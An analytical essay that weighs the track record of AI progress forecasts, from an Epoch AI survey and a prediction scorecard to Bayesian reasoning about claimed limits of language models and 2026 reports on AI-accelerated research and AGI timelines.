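Surveys avoid some of these problems because they collect many people's forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025.

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
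| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were right, on the whole, to expect very fast progress on the benchmarks. They overestimated progress on one of the four and clearly underestimated it on two. Some forecasters had help from o3's announced results, which had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. Their largest error was on revenue, which was almost double the forecast. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that with a correct one they would probably still have forecast no more than about $19 billion.

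The organisers recruited mainly through their newsletter and social media, so the sample was not neutral. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They forecast about as well as those who expected it later, who did slightly better by a margin that could easily be chance. People can therefore agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree sharply about the technology's long-term future.

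The panel also expected OpenAI to take longer than it did to raise its rating of how much its models could help with biological and chemical weapons. Epoch AI notes that another study found the same bias among biology experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests).

### The scorecard

This table applies the rule to individual forecasts, including several from earlier stages of the debate.

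| Who | Prediction | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | Best score on MATH about 13% | June 2022 | 50.3% | Wrong, too low |
| Alexander, 2022 | An image model gets three of five prompts right | June 2025 | Five of five | Right |
| Alexander, 2022 | DALL-E 3 solves such problems | About 2024 | Two of five | Wrong, too fast |
| Metaculus forecasters | A model wins Alexander's bet in 2023 | End of 2023 | Two of five | Wrong, too fast |
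| Chollet, 2024 | Doubts that the largest model will reach 80% on ARC | June 2025 | o3 scored 87.5% with extra compute | Wrong, if o3 counts |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Did not happen | Wrong, too fast |
| Marcus, for 2025 | No AGI | End of 2025 | None | Right |
| Marcus, for 2025 | No system does more than four of the ten tasks | End of 2025 | None did, by his count | Right |
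| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI | 2027 | | Open |
| Brundage, 2024 | AI does eight of the ten tasks | End of 2027 | | Open |
| Marcus, 2025 | Image models still fail in ways that are easy to find | End of 2027 | | Open |
| Marcus, for 2026 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | | Open |
| Branwen, 2020 | Larger networks bring ever more sophisticated behaviour | None | | Not testable |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Running models longer replaces making them bigger | 2025 | No quantity named | Not testable |
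| Marcus, 2022 | Scaling alone will not fix reasoning or truthfulness | None | | Not testable |
| LeCun, 2023 | Larger models and more data will not fix reasoning and planning | None | | Not testable |

Most of the predictions marked wrong misjudged the speed of progress, some overestimating it and others underestimating it. None of Marcus's predictions in the table is marked wrong, but the two marked right were both that something would not happen within a year. None of his predictions there tests his best-known claim, that scaling alone will not fix reasoning.

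### Do reasoning models count as language models?

Several of these verdicts depend on whether reasoning models such as o1 and its successors are language models with more computation or a new kind of system. If they are language models, the approach the critics doubted went on to solve problems they had thought it could not solve, but if they are a new kind of system, the critics can say that the old kind stalled.

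Marcus takes the second view. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, published in February 2025, he claimed that recent events had vindicated his 2022 essay because developers had needed new techniques, as he had predicted. He also pointed out that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a "rule-based reward system" that checks some kinds of answer, and he counted this as a success for neurosymbolic AI. He made his clearest concession in the same post, writing that the essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work". Deep Research is OpenAI's tool for writing long research reports.

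Marcus's claim about R1 is weak. The rules mark the model's answers during training but aren't used when people run the model. He had asked for explicit rules that handle inference, but in R1 the network does all of it. If marking answers with a rule makes a system neurosymbolic, so does comparing a network's guesses with the correct labels, and most of the deep learning he criticised in 2018 would qualify.

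Coding agents fit his argument better. Their harness runs ordinary programs, such as a compiler or a set of tests, and passes the results back to the model as it works. YesPress, an unsigned website and so a weak source, reports that in April 2026 Marcus called Claude Code "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM". A scaling supporter could answer that the same harness achieved little with the models of 2022, so most of the improvement must have come from the network. The harness and the network were probably both necessary, and nobody has published a clean measurement of how much each contributed.

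Chollet had said that a model needs to adapt while it works on a new problem. He treated o3 as a departure from plain language models because it seemed to adapt in this way. Proponents reply that the architecture has not changed. R1, for example, is still an autoregressive transformer, like the V3 model it came from.

On the engineering the proponents are right, but that doesn't decide every prediction. The original wording matters more:

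- Marcus in 2022 and LeCun in 2023 made claims about larger models and more data, which the success of R1 doesn't contradict.
- Patel asked Chollet about the largest model a year later. If o3 counts as a language model, Chollet's doubt was wrong. If it doesn't, no plain language model has put his doubt to the test.
- Kambhampati said that language models cannot plan on their own. o1-preview's success on the ordinary block puzzles refutes him only if o1-preview is a language model.
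- LeCun called autoregressive models doomed. Reasoning models are autoregressive whatever else people call them, so a new label can't protect this claim.

The label makes no difference to the proponents' two positions either. Reasoning models support the view that compute drives progress through whatever method uses it best, but not the view that pre-training is sufficient, because they needed RL.

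Both sides have set these criteria after seeing the results. In December 2025 Marcus, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, wrote of the idea that scaling language models would lead to AGI, "I said it would never work. It didn't." He is right so far, since nobody has reached AGI that way, but his prediction has no deadline. LeCun made a similar prediction, also without a deadline, in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*: "This is just not going to happen." He conceded a smaller point in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (2026), saying he was surprised that "a simple form of temporal prediction works so well for text", after he had worked on the same idea for video for at least ten years.

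### The errors that people remember

Any record of predictions like this one depends on which forecasts people still quote. People repeat striking mistakes for years but rarely mention correct forecasts that something dull would continue.

In a January 2022 conversation with Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*), LeCun said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Optimists like to quote this remark. It had no deadline, so it is not testable under the rule, though it now looks wrong. LeCun also said there was no question that machines would eventually match human intelligence in every domain, but that it was "a lot harder than many of those guys think it is", meaning Musk and others. That was a fair warning about forecasts such as Musk's for 2025, but people quote it much less.

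Bets are also a selected sample. Marcus stayed out of the bet about the five pictures because he thought it was stupid, so Alexander's win is evidence about Vitor's judgement, not Marcus's. People also grade their own forecasts generously. Alexander claimed victory almost three years early, and in April 2025 Marcus thought all 25 of his predictions for the year were on track, although he later scored one of the high-confidence ones as wrong.

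A forecaster could also be right every time for the wrong reasons, as Luu points out in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*. Zitron, another widely cited sceptic, called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue rose by 22% the next year. Luu objects even more to Zitron's argument, which relied on doubtful outside estimates of Facebook's traffic.

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and promised to review them every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) was the seventh update. Brooks still grades his own predictions, but because the list is public, he can't leave out the ones that failed.

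## What the record says about forecasts of limits

When someone claims that language models have reached a limit, critics' past mistakes are evidence against the claim only to the extent that it rests on the same reasoning. A person who doubted in 2021 that models would solve school maths problems, and now doubts that they can run a company, may be repeating a mistake or making an unrelated claim.

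### How much one result should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives how much a result should change the odds that the current architecture can reach human-level generality with more compute and training. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the result if the architecture can reach it, divided by the probability of the result if it can't.

Suppose reasoning models solve most competition maths problems, and this result had a 90% probability under the optimistic hypothesis. How far it shifts the odds towards that hypothesis depends on which pessimistic hypothesis is the alternative. Each row below starts from even odds, and the probabilities are only illustrative.

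| Pessimistic hypothesis | Probability it gave to the result | Its chance of being true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Errors ruin every long chain of reasoning | 5% | 5% |
| Models reason well only near their training data | 60% | 40% |
| Models master what a program can check, and little else | 90% | 50% |

The maths scores nearly rule out the hypothesis in the top row, but they aren't evidence against the one in the bottom row, which also predicted high scores.

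It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. In the middle row, the result shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. Ten independent results of that strength would shift them by a factor of 58, but ten maths benchmarks are not independent. Once models have done well on one, both sides expect them to do well on the next, so the later scores barely change the odds.

Some results support opposing hypotheses. Suppose the near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch had a 30% chance under the optimistic hypothesis and a 70% chance under the pessimistic one. Suppose also that the rise in scores to 62.7% within six months had a 50% chance under the optimistic hypothesis and a 20% chance under the pessimistic one. Multiplying the ratios, 30/70 and 50/20, gives about 1.07, so the two results almost cancel out.

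Hardly anyone in the debate wrote down such probabilities beforehand, so a critic can say afterwards that the theory always allowed for good maths scores, and an optimist can say the same about a bad launch.

### Two lessons from the same history

Many people conclude that the critics have been wrong so often that nobody should take the next barrier seriously. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for repeated events, if s out of n claimed barriers have fallen, the chance that the next one falls is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With five out of five, that is 86%.

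But people notice the barriers that fall and tend to forget those still standing. If three more are standing, the figure drops to 60%. The barriers that fell were also alike, since a program can check the answers to maths problems, block puzzles and ARC grids. The record therefore gives good reason to doubt that any checkable task will stay out of reach, but only weak reason to expect good judgement on tasks that can't be checked. It gives even weaker reason to doubt a forecast that something won't happen within a year, because Marcus's forecasts of that kind did well. Optimists' early dates for AGI also warrant scepticism, since such dates have already passed without it.

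A critic can instead argue that if each barrier took a different method to overcome, progress depends on developers continuing to find new methods. Larger models alone were not enough to solve MATH, and developers also needed written steps, voting and better data. They later added reinforcement learning, and then harnesses that preserve a model's reasoning between moves.

That is a fair description of the history, but it doesn't imply that progress will stop. Future progress depends on how often researchers find new methods. If they find useful ones at random, once every two years on average, the chance of waiting more than three years for the next is 22%. If the average is once a decade, the chance is 74%. Most of the past methods were simple, and supporters of scaling had described two of them, RL and longer thinking, before either worked well. This suggests that such methods are not especially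 rare, though a few years of history can't establish a rate.

### How long until the next paradigm?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander tries to estimate how often much bigger breakthroughs occur. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs an advance as large as the transformer, which dates from 2017, or modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has an even chance of lasting another *a* years. In its usual form, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more years is *a*/(*a* + *t*).

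The transformer has lasted nine years, so there is a 25% chance that its successor arrives within three. Deep learning has lasted 16 years, so its successor has the same chance of arriving within about five. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks language models can't become AGI should not assume that AGI is far off.

His own list of landmarks shows how unreliable Lindy's law is. The list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1970 the law would have given even odds of a successor within three years, but it took 40. The forecast also depends on which landmark you count from. Counting from chain of thought and test-time compute, which he lists under 2024, gives a 25% chance of a successor within eight months. And the next big advance may not be the one needed for AGI.

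Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that companies have little reason to gamble on a new paradigm while adding compute to language models still produces results. If that stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies tried existing proposals, and then scaling would resume where it had left off. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went into building up scale that companies now have.

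This works only if one of the proposals is good enough. *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement* considers the objection that somebody would already have found a much more powerful paradigm if one existed. It concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but gives a few examples, such as wheels on suitcases. These examples don't help either side much, because a powerful idea could be found tomorrow or overlooked for decades.

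### Can models supply the methods?

New methods should arrive faster if AI speeds up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

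If METR is right, its finding weakens the critics' lesson about new methods, because models are helping to produce those methods. It also weakens the claim that compute alone drives progress. But outsiders can't check the finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

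There is also evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about real tasks inside their companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If the length of tasks that models can do doubled every four months, they would close a 33-fold gap in only 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, so the gap may be widening.

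Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. But in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Even if they are right, the company's overall progress has only doubled.

### Limits that people claim now

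Ord makes the most specific of the current claims. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he wrote that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with extra compute still helping, but perhaps half as much as it had since 2020. In February 2026 he thought companies could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and about tenfold again before each further gain made training far more expensive.

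Ord doesn't claim that the scaling laws will fail, and he allows that a new kind of scaling could take over, so some apparent tests of his argument are irrelevant. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published a record of how its pre-training perplexity, another way to express the loss, improved over time. A continued fall in perplexity would show that the scaling laws still hold, but not that the gains are still useful or affordable. METR's finding doesn't refute Ord either, since he expected researchers to matter more as compute mattered less. But it suggests that overall progress could speed up even if he is right about compute.

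Sutskever makes a milder claim, about where the next gains will come from, and gives no date. Transformer quotes him as calling 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and saying it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes his reason from 2024, that data is not growing because "we have but one internet". Anthropic's acceleration fits his claim quite well, if METR is right that compute was not responsible. But Transformer's article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

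LeCun's claim that machines need world models has no date either. In its favour, a robot using V-JEPA 2, a model based on his approach, moved unfamiliar objects on command. His comparison with teenage drivers is weaker evidence against language models than it seems, because other systems can also need enormous amounts of experience. Waymo's self-driving system, which learns from experience and is not a language model, has driven more than 200 million miles, or hundreds of human lifetimes of driving. Google DeepMind also plans to build large world models, so LeCun's idea could succeed as an addition to the systems he criticises.

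Other critics say that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. Developers freeze a model's parameters before release, so whatever it learns from one customer lasts only as long as the text or notes it can read back. Commenters on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay discussed Steven Byrnes's argument that RL can't turn a system that learned by imitation into a true continual learner. One replied that RL already changes the parameters during training, and that the obstacle may be cost, because each customer would need a separate copy of the model and would have to start again whenever a better one came out.

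Another reader answered that speed matters too. An assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in five or ten. GPT-6 Astra learned new games quickly without changing its parameters, so memory can replace some parameter updates. But a game lasts only hundreds of moves, so this result may not extend to a job that lasts years.

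*A Bear Case*, published by Thane Ruthenis in early 2025, made the broadest claim. Ruthenis expected language models to become useful tools by the 2030s but never AGI, because he thought they could solve only problems close to those in their training data. He thought AGI needed a different approach, perhaps 5 to 15 years away. He mostly expected models to beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025, but the best score was only about 41%. He doubted that longer chains of thought would lead to "math being solved", and wrote that if that happened, it might invalidate his other predictions.

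That exception may soon matter, because Zvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He also reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the machine-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is one blogger's account, and it concerns a single theorem. RL also has its best automatic checks in mathematics, so even a confirmed proof would be little evidence of whether models can do work that nobody can check.

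Of the dates below, 2027 is Ord's and 2030 is roughly Ruthenis's. The others are suggestions, because the people making the claims gave none.

| Claimed limit | What would support it | What would count against it | Check by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: compute brings slower progress from 2027 | Epoch AI's index grows much more slowly than 15 points a year, or keeps pace only at soaring cost per task | It keeps growing by about 15 points a year at a stable cost per task | End of 2028 |
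| Sutskever: the next gains need new research | A new training method matches the leading models with far less compute | Larger runs of known methods keep bringing equal gains | End of 2028 |
| LeCun: machines need world models | A world-model system clearly beats language models at planning unfamiliar physical tasks | A robot run by a language model learns such tasks in a few hours | End of 2030 |
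| Models can't learn on the job | After a year in one workplace, an agent does no better than a new copy with the same notes | It does clearly better than the new copy | End of 2028 |
| Ruthenis: language models remain tools | Models still need people to direct work that has no automatic check | A language model takes over all the work of a research team | 2030 |

### How far apart the forecasts are

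The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, expects Ruthenis's claim to fail very soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. It defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

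These forecasts have moved a lot. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) warned in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder.

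METR's report then became the largest single reason for the November change. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group read METR's results as showing that AI was speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November, which even its most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

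A result that surprises everyone can still favour one forecast over another. If the result had a 1% chance under a slower model, it would shift the odds about fourfold towards the faster model, although both models were probably wrong about something. The shift would be much smaller if the true figure were nearer METR's alternative estimate of 1.4. A three-year change is large given that the public can't see the report's best evidence.

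Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Half the respondents in Epoch AI's survey did not expect full automation by 2030. These forecasts are not directly comparable, since an AI that could replace a company's researchers might still be unable to do many other jobs.

The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Anthropic's chief executive has called for such a slowdown, and several competitors have supported him. If companies did slow development in 2027, progress might slow for a reason unrelated to the architecture, and Ord's forecast could seem to come true without being tested.
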